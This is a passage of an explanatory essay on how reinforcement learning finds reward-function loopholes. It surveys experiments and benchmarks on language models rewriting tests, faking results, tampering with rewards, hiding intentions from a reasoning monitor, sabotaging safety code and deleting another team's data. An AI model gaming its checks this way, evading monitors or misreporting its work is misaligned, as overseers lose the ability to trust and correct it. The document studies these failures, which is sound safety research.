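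GRPO gives a single success a weight of 3.9 in a group of 16 attempts and 7.9 in a group of 64. If half the group had succeeded, each success would have a weight of only 1. Rare successes therefore get extra weight, whether they solve the task or exploit a loophole. GRPO also cancels the size of the reward difference, so an attempt that earns just 0.01 more than 15 others with equal rewards still gets a weight of 3.9.

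The table shows how long an exploit takes to reach half of all attempts when Δ is 1. The middle column is for rewards normalised as in GRPO, with very large groups.

| Starting share | Plain gradient | Normalised rewards | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

Step sizes aren't comparable across methods, so only comparisons within a column are informative. An exploit that starts 1,000 times as rare as another takes about 1,000 times as long under the plain gradient, 32 times as long with normalised rewards, and only twice as long under the natural gradient.

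### Delay without a ceiling

In all three cases p keeps rising towards 1. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the plain method converges to the highest-scoring behaviour from any starting point, however many behaviours there are. After time t, the average reward is at most a constant divided by t below the best possible. Exact gradients are unrealistic, but *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves eventual convergence for gradients estimated from samples too, under some conditions on how the model represents its options. Searching locally therefore delays an exploit but doesn't limit how often the model ends up using it.

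The delay can be very long if an honest behaviour scores almost as well as the exploit. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three behaviours have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which can stand for an exploit, an honest solution and a failure. When the exploit starts at 5 per cent and the honest solution at 1 per cent, training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. When the starting shares are swapped, training first moves towards the honest solution and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it, so a developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have an honest model.

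Learning something else can also hold an exploit back. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a model that learns two tasks with some shared weights. If J₁ and J₂ are its success rates, then

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the earlier equation with Δ = 1, and the second is interference from the other task. Suppose J₁ is the rate of an exploit on one kind of task and J₂ the success rate on another kind. When J₁ is 0.1 per cent and J₂ is 50 per cent, the second term is over 100 times as large as the first, so the exploit becomes rarer. As J₂ approaches 100 per cent, the interference disappears and the exploit can start growing again.

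In some cases, the best-scoring behaviour never takes over. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that the natural gradient, when estimated from samples, can settle permanently on a worse option. The learner may sample that option first and reinforce it so quickly that it never tries the others enough. This could keep an exploit from taking over, but it could just as easily make one permanent when an honest solution would have scored higher.

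Making training prefer flat regions also seems to delay reward hacking without preventing it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two. With two methods that favour flat regions, sharpness-aware minimisation and a gradient penalty, the true reward was still 0.44 and 0.39 respectively after one pass, but it was also 0 after two. Allowing only updates in directions used during a short period of training on clean data worked better, keeping the true reward above 0.5 through both passes. That method needs clean data, so the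 protection comes from information about the true objective that the developers supply.

### Measuring the growth of planted exploits

The equations predict how starting frequency affects growth, and Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests this prediction directly. The company, which sells computing and tools for AI training, asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded those that contained a particular word. Training ran for 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

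| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Copper" was 25 times as rare as "forgotten" at the start but took only about four times as long. The plain equation predicts 20 times as long, the version with normalised rewards 5.7 times, and the natural gradient 2.3 times. So rarity was much less of an obstacle in this experiment than the plain equation suggests.

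Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, but these results don't support so broad a claim. The rarest word appeared in about one story in 640, and a run of 12,800 stories can't show what happens to an exploit with a probability of one in a billion. The percentages also look like counts out of 640. If so, "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" appeared only one, two and three times before training, so their true frequencies are uncertain.

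A second set of experiments varied the honest task instead. The model had to write short texts that followed explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences, and it was secretly rewarded for using the word "silver". When the model got partial credit and could improve gradually, "silver" reached half of all texts after 58 steps, or 77 with a slightly different set of rules. That took 38 steps when the model earned nothing unless it satisfied every rule, which it almost never did, and 47 when only the easiest rule counted and the model already followed it. Exploits seem to grow fastest when the model can't earn more by gradually improving at the honest task, either because it almost never succeeds or because it already does.

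Adding a check that penalises a known exploit may backfire if it makes the task much harder. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The rule sped up the spread of "silver", apparently because it also ruled out many ordinary words and made the honest reward harder to raise.

### Two models out of eight

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit that involves real cheating. The model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression that equals a target such as 57. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. U is 1 if the test passes. V is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers kept V out of training.

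Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the real puzzle, although the same loophole was open to them throughout. Each run included at most about 160,000 attempts, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt would have had no more than a 15 per cent chance of appearing even once. Several of the six may not have sampled a successful cheat often enough to learn from it.

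The exploit that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned was also close to honest behaviour. When it couldn't reach 57, it changed the target in the puzzle file to 175, a number it had reached. After training, it did something like this in about 60 per cent of attempts, but it never edited the test.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had cheated before, reached cheating rates above 96 per cent in the final evaluation.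 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3 per cent of the time when it always chose the most likely next token and 85.0 per cent under ordinary sampling. When it cheated, it nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had.

Examples have such an effect because imitation doesn't have to wait for the model to sample the behaviour. In the two-behaviour model, training on demonstrations of the exploit gives

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)²

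which takes p from 0.1 per cent to half in about 4 units of time instead of 506. If only 1.2 per cent of the demonstrations show the exploit, a perfect imitator ends up producing it 1.2 per cent of the time. From there, plain policy gradient with Δ = 1 needs about 46 units to reach half, compared with 500,000 from one in a million.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the same reinforcement learning with the same flawed U, so only the starting frequency of cheating changed. The cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other countermeasure they tried.

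Some models rarely cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20 per cent. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. A larger share made cheating start earlier in all three. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80 per cent whatever the share, but the two Qwen models levelled off at about 19 and 40 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were cheats and reached 45 to 52 per cent with larger shares.

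The equations predict the result for Llama-3.2-3B but not the levelling off of the Qwen models. The runs may have been too short, or honest solutions may have scored so well on the easier puzzles that the exploit had no advantage there. If every attempt at a puzzle passes the test, GRPO gives all of them a weight of zero, and training no longer changes how often the model cheats on that puzzle.

### When cheating takes over

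For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs to study the timing of this process. They trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code, so a model could write its own lenient version. In the second, code that passed only the examples in the prompt earned full reward. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

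The initial cheating rate did not determine the onset. One starting model cheated more often than another before training, yet took much longer to reach the halfway point. This doesn't contradict the experiment with secret words, which kept the starting model fixed and varied only the word. Starting models also differ in how well they do the honest task and in how easily a cheat learned on one problem spreads to others. Repeated runs with identical settings also had different onsets, because chance determines which attempts appear early.

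Sampling more attempts per problem made cheating take over sooner. Deng and colleagues think this is because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of using the exploit, a group of 16 has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing it and a group of 64 has a 6.2 per cent chance. The normalisation in GRPO probably adds to the effect, because it gives a lone success twice as much weight in a group of 64 as in a group of 16. Developers often increase the number of attempts to help a model find rare correct solutions to hard problems, which also helps it find rare exploits.

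Training on the easiest problems first, a common practice, also led to cheating earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end of the run, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with a cheat. That explanation fits the finding that "silver" spread fastest when the honest task was hopeless.

They also built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, cheating and other attempts on each problem, without simulating the network's weights. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight different training set-ups. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. They then used the simulator to help choose four problem orders. In real training,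 the onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the share of honest, correct solutions before the onset was slightly higher. Such a delay could greatly benefit a developer with a fixed budget, though a longer run might still reach the onset.

The sampling method used in these runs can impose a stricter limit. At each step, the model chose only among the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. An exploit that depends on a token outside that set cannot appear, however many attempts the model makes, unless training on other attempts makes the token likely enough to be included.

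### Small exploits that lead to larger ones

Reinforcement learning may reach an exploit in two stages even when the exploit is too rare to find directly. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt of editing the code that calculates its reward. In a million attempts, there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that it does so. But suppose the model writes special cases for the visible tests once in 1,000 attempts, and would edit the reward code once in 1,000 attempts if writing special cases became routine. A run of a million attempts can then easily get through both stages.

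In a controlled experiment in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery. The final model sometimes rewrote its own reward function, which it had never had the opportunity to do during training. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials, but a policy gradient can amplify behaviour that rare. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being told to, and one of the loopholes involved tampering with the reward.

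*Countdown-Code* is a more recent example. After training models on the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3 per cent in the original model to 38 per cent after reinforcement learning, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4 to 41 per cent. On the puzzle the models mostly cheated by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval they wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. A language model identified the cheats, and it agreed with human reviewers fairly well but not perfectly.

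In *SimHack*, how far cheating spread to other problems depended heavily on which problem it started with. According to the simulator, the three problems whose cheats spread most all produced shortcuts such as a list of memorised answers. These cheats were much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but they came to dominate training. Someone who counted the most common failures before a run would therefore have focused on the wrong ones.

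Exploits don't always spread in this way. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes trying to produce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than it expected, and it suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily after supervised fine-tuning. Of the three models that Khalifa and colleagues tested on HumanEval, Qwen3-8B also had the smallest increase, to 17 per cent.

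### Turner and Christiano on unexplored rewards

Researchers had argued about the importance of exploration before most of these experiments were run. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objected to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. The agent may later learn that pressing a certain button would also deliver reward, but it has never earned reward by pressing the button or thinking about it, so it has no particular motive to press it.

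Turner knew about convergence theorems like the one by Mei and colleagues, but thought they were irrelevant in practice because they require the agent to keep trying every action. He compared the agent to a person who has never taken cocaine. However rewarding the drug would be, it hasn't reinforced the habit in that person, who can decide to avoid it to keep the habit from forming. A capable agent might likewise avoid an action because it predicted that the reward would change its goals. Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan ahead with a model of the world.

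Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies and that a safety strategy might try to take advantage of this. But he doubted that it would fail in the way Turner described. If a system has an accurate model of the world, a policy that selects actions for their expected reward will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task, so he expected training to favour it over time. He also thought this would require no unusual exploration. Unless developers take extraordinary care, ordinary training will sometimes give the highest reward to something other than completing the task, and each such case reinforces the policy that selects actions for their expected reward.

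Turner replied that Christiano had given a reason to expect the outcome but hadn't explained how training would produce it. Supervised learning supplies a gradient towards the right answer, but reinforcement learning can't update on experiences the agent hasn't had. He added that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as finishing the task. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that could foresee how a reward would change it should also be able to foresee the reward itself, and would probably pursue it.

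In the growth equation, Turner's argument is mainly about p and Christiano's is mainly about Δ. An exploit whose p is practically zero stays there even if Δ is enormous. But if a reward-focused way of thinking has a p of 0.1 per cent and does better on only one task in 20, so that Δ is 0.05, the natural gradient raises p to one half in about 138 units of time. The plain gradient takes about 10,000, so a real run may end before then even if Christiano is right about the direction.

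Several of the results support Turner's point about exploration. Under reinforcement learning alone, six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* never learned an exploit that was available in every puzzle. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. But a developer who relies on an exploit's rarity needs to know how rare it is, which is difficult to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits before they became common by prompting a model with reasoning that makes cheating more likely and correcting for the effect of the prompt. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

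These exploits provide little evidence about Turner's claim that agents won't come to value reward itself, because a model can learn to overwrite a test without representing reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested something closer to Christiano's prediction. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned the other copy on the same documents with the preferences reversed. If a model cares only about the user, each copy should write code in the style that the user prefers in its documents.

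The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. The late checkpoint's belief about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept the promise, while the early checkpoint's belief had little effect.

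This supports Christiano's expectation that training favours policies that take account of reward. It doesn't establish that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. The checkpoints also came from a run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Turner has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward therefore have a p well above zero from the first step, and training can reinforce them like any other behaviour.

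## What large-scale training has produced

In the reinforcement learning experiments, researchers planted most of the loopholes themselves and used small models. Developers of large models have found similar exploits in training where they meant the objective to be sound. According to NIST, the American standards institute, developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. Everyone agrees that training exploits a flawed score to some degree, so whether these cases count against the claim that gradient descent exploits flaws less than exhaustive search depends on how extreme the exploits are.

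### Three grades of extremeness

Exploits can be graded by the damage they do:

- Mild gaming of the metric. The model does the task but adds something that raises its score, such as length or flattery, and V ends up somewhat lower than it could have been.
- Defeating the evaluator. The score no longer depends on whether the model did the task, for instance because it altered the tests. The damage stays within the task.
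- Harm beyond the task. The model damages something the task did not concern, such as other people's files, or works against the people who oversee it.

Fears about argmax mostly concern harm beyond the task, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) grades exploits by what the model manipulates. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are surface features of the answer, the reasoning behind the answer, the evaluator, and the environment in which the evaluation takes place. Rewriting a unit test is in the highest level. It would be in the middle if exploits were graded by damage, because a program that doesn't work is an ordinary failure if someone notices.

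Mild gaming is the most common result of training on human preferences. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this preference, and the trained model then pads its answers with repetition and formatting. Wang and colleagues cite research in which length accounted for a large part of the measured gains from this training. Flattery arises in the same way. Wang and colleagues also report that larger models flatter more because they are better at inferring what a user already believes.

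### Sudden drops in the true reward

The first systematic evidence on more serious failures came from small agents in simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train agents on nine flawed rewards in four settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

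In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. With small networks, the agent merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. With networks above a certain size, it kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose all 20 cars average 20 metres per second when the car merges, and the other 19 average 25 when it doesn't. Counting the stopped car's speed as zero, the average rises to 23.75, but that car never finishes its journey. This solution belongs in the middle grade because it defeated the purpose of the speed measurement without tampering with it.

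Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards, then lowered the true one. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. Giving the agent better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic simulation. The last two results compare true reward (V) at roughly equal proxy reward (U), as Garrabrant wanted, but the agents compared were all trained by gradient descent and differed in ability. Agents trained by the same search method can therefore still differ in true reward when their proxy rewards are similar.

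The other four proxies did not cause a drop in true reward. One rewarded an agent flying a plane in a video game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

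### Exploits in developers' own training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a large reasoning model that was being trained to write code that passed tests. It found two tricks that nobody had planted and that worked in almost any task. One made the program exit early and report success before the tests had finished. The other raised an exception that caused the test software to skip the tests. Both are clear cases of defeating the evaluator, and both spread during training until the team repaired the environments.

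A second language model that read the first one's reasoning caught 95 per cent of these exploits, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor given only the first model's actions. The team then added the second model's verdict to the reward, which made it part of U. With enough training, gradient descent exploited the second model's errors as well, and the first model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention to do so.

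In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for harm from reward hacking that extended beyond the task. They gave a pretrained model documents describing several exploits, then trained it in coding environments where those exploits worked. The environments came from Anthropic's production training. One exploit was an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with, so that every test of an answer passes.

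Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about concealing them in about half of its answers. In about 12 per cent of trials it sabotaged code meant for AI safety research. Training on an exploit of the middle grade therefore produced behaviour of the most serious grade, which the reward had never directly encouraged.

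However, when the training prompts presented exploiting the tests as acceptable, the model cheated just as much but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the search method and the flaw in the reward were the same. Because the documents made the exploits easier to find, the experiment is better evidence about the consequences of learning to cheat than about how often models learn to cheat without such help.

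Imitation can produce a similar escalation. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks whose exploits vary in how harmful they are. Fine-tuning a model on mildly harmful exploits greatly increased its successful use of more serious ones. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

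### Reinforcement learning, or something that came with it?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on practical tasks that used tools, such as searching logs, training a small classifier and speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution and some natural shortcuts. In one, the agent had to extract records from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier, but it read the script that checked submissions, then handed in invented accuracy figures and an empty model file.

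Cheating rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. The table shows the percentages for six of the models. The harder variants had the same loopholes but took more work to solve honestly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
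| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training consisted mainly of imitating good answers. R1-Zero cheated more often in all four families of tasks, and the overall gap is too large for chance, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.1 to 2.6 per cent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent for R1-Zero.

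Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the models differ in their whole later training. R1-Zero never went through the imitation stage, which might have taught it to follow the intent of a task, and that could explain some of the gap. Gradient descent trained both models, so even if reinforcement learning caused the gap, the result would be evidence about the objective and the source of the training samples, not about how either model compares with one found by exhaustive search.

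Greater ability alone does not explain the cheating either. R1-Zero solved only 3.4 percentage points more tasks than V3 but cheated more than 20 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks of the 13 models and did not cheat on the standard ones.

Even when a model's weights stay fixed, its cheating rate depends partly on how difficult the tasks are and how much opportunity they give it to cheat. Every model cheated more on the harder variants, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. When Thaman closed loopholes by restricting access to files and checking each step, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

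Models sometimes look for loopholes even where few exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 problems from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each, and removed every trace of the real fixes from the environment. Nearly all the models still looked for the answer, especially on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's version history for later changes. Others examined the raw storage behind that history, or searched the rest of the disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the source.

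Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, since searching for leaked fixes would have earned reward there, but the study observed finished models and did not vary their training. It also counted attempts rather than successes, and some of the commands on its list have legitimate uses. For example, its most serious category includes queries about installed packages, which could help diagnose at least two of the problems, one a failure to link to an installed library and the other involving an Arch Linux package.

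*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that developers of commercial models keep their training recipes secret, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of optimising a reward. Researchers who want to separate that effect from other causes have to train models themselves.

### Size and time in a controlled run

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with open models and about 3,200 programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, including the object that compares as equal to anything. They measured V with a complete set of tests that was not used in training. They counted a solution as a cheat if it scored at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and less than 10 per cent on the complete ones.

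Beigi and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training budget and the same loopholes. The final cheating rate was 8 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent with 7 billion and 65 per cent with 14 billion, and neither longer training nor more opportunity can explain the difference. The researchers see a threshold in these figures, but three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. Size may also increase cheating through several abilities, such as learning faster from each step or being better at writing a working exploit.

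Within a single run, more training eventually made the outcome worse. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. Cheating stayed above 25 per cent only from step 164, so a developer who waited for frequent cheating would have stopped about 60 steps too late.

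The model learned about the loopholes well before it used them regularly. Beigi and colleagues showed it the same solutions throughout training and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies. The model passed a set threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the test result at step 47, and for explaining an exploit at step 103. A score combining all three abilities predicted later cheating, even among checkpoints that still rarely cheated.

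A model can know about an exploit without using it. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters got the highest combined score in these comparisons but cheated in only 48 per cent of attempts. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in much larger training runs, where checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

At step 180, the researchers copied the 14-billion-parameter model and changed the reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model exploited whichever one remained. When they rewarded the model for passing the complete tests, cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the model could still explain the exploits just as well. After 80 steps of training with this reward, they restored the flawed one, and cheating rose to 25 per cent within 22 steps.

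Beigi and colleagues take the quick return of cheating as a sign that the model had kept what it had learned about the proxy. That may be right, but the higher starting rate is a simpler cause that would have a similar effect. Cheating restarted from about 3 per cent of attempts instead of almost none, and a policy gradient amplifies a behaviour much faster when it is already more common. Either way, a short period of training on a good reward did not return the model to its original state.

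All these exploits are of the middle grade, but there is a sign of wider effects. Across checkpoints, the combined score explained 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The score and the misaligned answers both rose during training, which accounts for some of that relationship, but the score began to rise about 45 steps earlier.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

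Gray Swan's benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

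| Model | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the one for Grok 4.7 from Fakti, and the one for the two Claude models from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Most of the cheating concerns the task itself, but some extends beyond it. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

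Cheating rates have fallen between some releases. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45.0 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, the rates without such an instruction were 13.3 per cent for Mythos Preview and 24.0 per cent for Opus 4.6. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because an agent facing an impossible task can only fail or cheat.

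Low rates of reward hacking partly reflect developers' work to prevent it, rather than any tendency of gradient descent to exploit flawed objectives less. In its September statement, Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, and warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

How often a model cheats also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, with no change to the models' weights.

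A small rate of cheating can still matter when an agent has many chances to cheat. If an agent has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each of 100 tasks, it has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. If the chance per task is 4.1 per cent, the chance of at least one cheat is 98 per cent.

Most known cases are far from catastrophic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified about 79 per cent as causing no damage or a recoverable loss, 17.1 per cent as causing damage that was costly to repair, and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Only 6.0 per cent of the reports concerned reward hacking, though the collection counts flattery and tampering with tests separately. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely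 to post about dramatic failures. The collection doesn't record how many tasks went well, so it can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

### What an argmax baseline would add

These results rule out a strong version of the claim that gradient descent exploits flawed objectives only mildly. Training found solutions that defeat the evaluator, both in small simulations and in frontier models, despite gradient descent's small steps and preference for flat regions. The most serious behaviour is rarer, and the clearest experimental case of it depended on documents that taught the model how to cheat.

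Nobody can run exhaustive search on these tasks to check whether it would have done worse. But if an agent's score rises without limit as its program runs faster, tampering with the timer beats any honest improvement, so argmax would tamper every time. The worst model in Thaman's benchmark cheated on only 15.8 per cent of the tasks that involved speeding up code, but its developer hadn't trained it on those tasks, so the rate doesn't measure how often a model would cheat if gradient descent optimised that score directly.

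When tests only pass or fail a program, a correct program and a perfect cheat both get the maximum score, so the result of an exhaustive search depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose it picks at random among all top-scoring programs of up to 2,000 characters, and that an honest solution needs 1,000 characters while a cheat needs 100. The cheat leaves room for 900 more characters of padding. Even with only two choices for each extra character, there are about 10²⁷¹ times as many versions of the cheat as of the honest solution, so the search would almost always return a cheat. The 65 per cent in Beigi and colleagues' largest reported run is well below that.

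An exhaustive search that broke ties in favour of honest programs would never cheat on a solvable problem, because it could always find the correct solution. A limited search often can't find it, and the higher cheating rates on difficult tasks suggest that this matters in practice. Gradient-trained models may therefore cheat in some cases because they are worse than exhaustive search at finding correct solutions.

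Best-of-n sampling from the starting model would be a more practical baseline, but none of these studies includes one at a matched proxy score. Beigi and colleagues' set-up would suit it well. One could sample programs from the 14-billion-parameter starting model until 86 per cent of the problems had one that passed the flawed tests, then measure what share of those passing programs were cheats. For the trained model, the share was roughly three-quarters. If sampling produced a much smaller share, gradient descent would have exploited the flaw more than random search did at the same score. The result is hard to predict, because enough sampling would also turn up cheats on problems that the starting model can't solve honestly.

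## When the trained system does its own search

Training searches over a model's weights, but the trained system may also run its own search when people use it. That second search can exploit a flawed objective heavily even if training did so only slightly.

In a chess program, for example, gradient descent may have set the position evaluator's weights in many small steps. But during a game, the program searches an enormous number of continuations and plays the move that leads to the best score. If the evaluator wrongly rates some rare kind of position as winning, the program will head for such positions whenever it can reach them.

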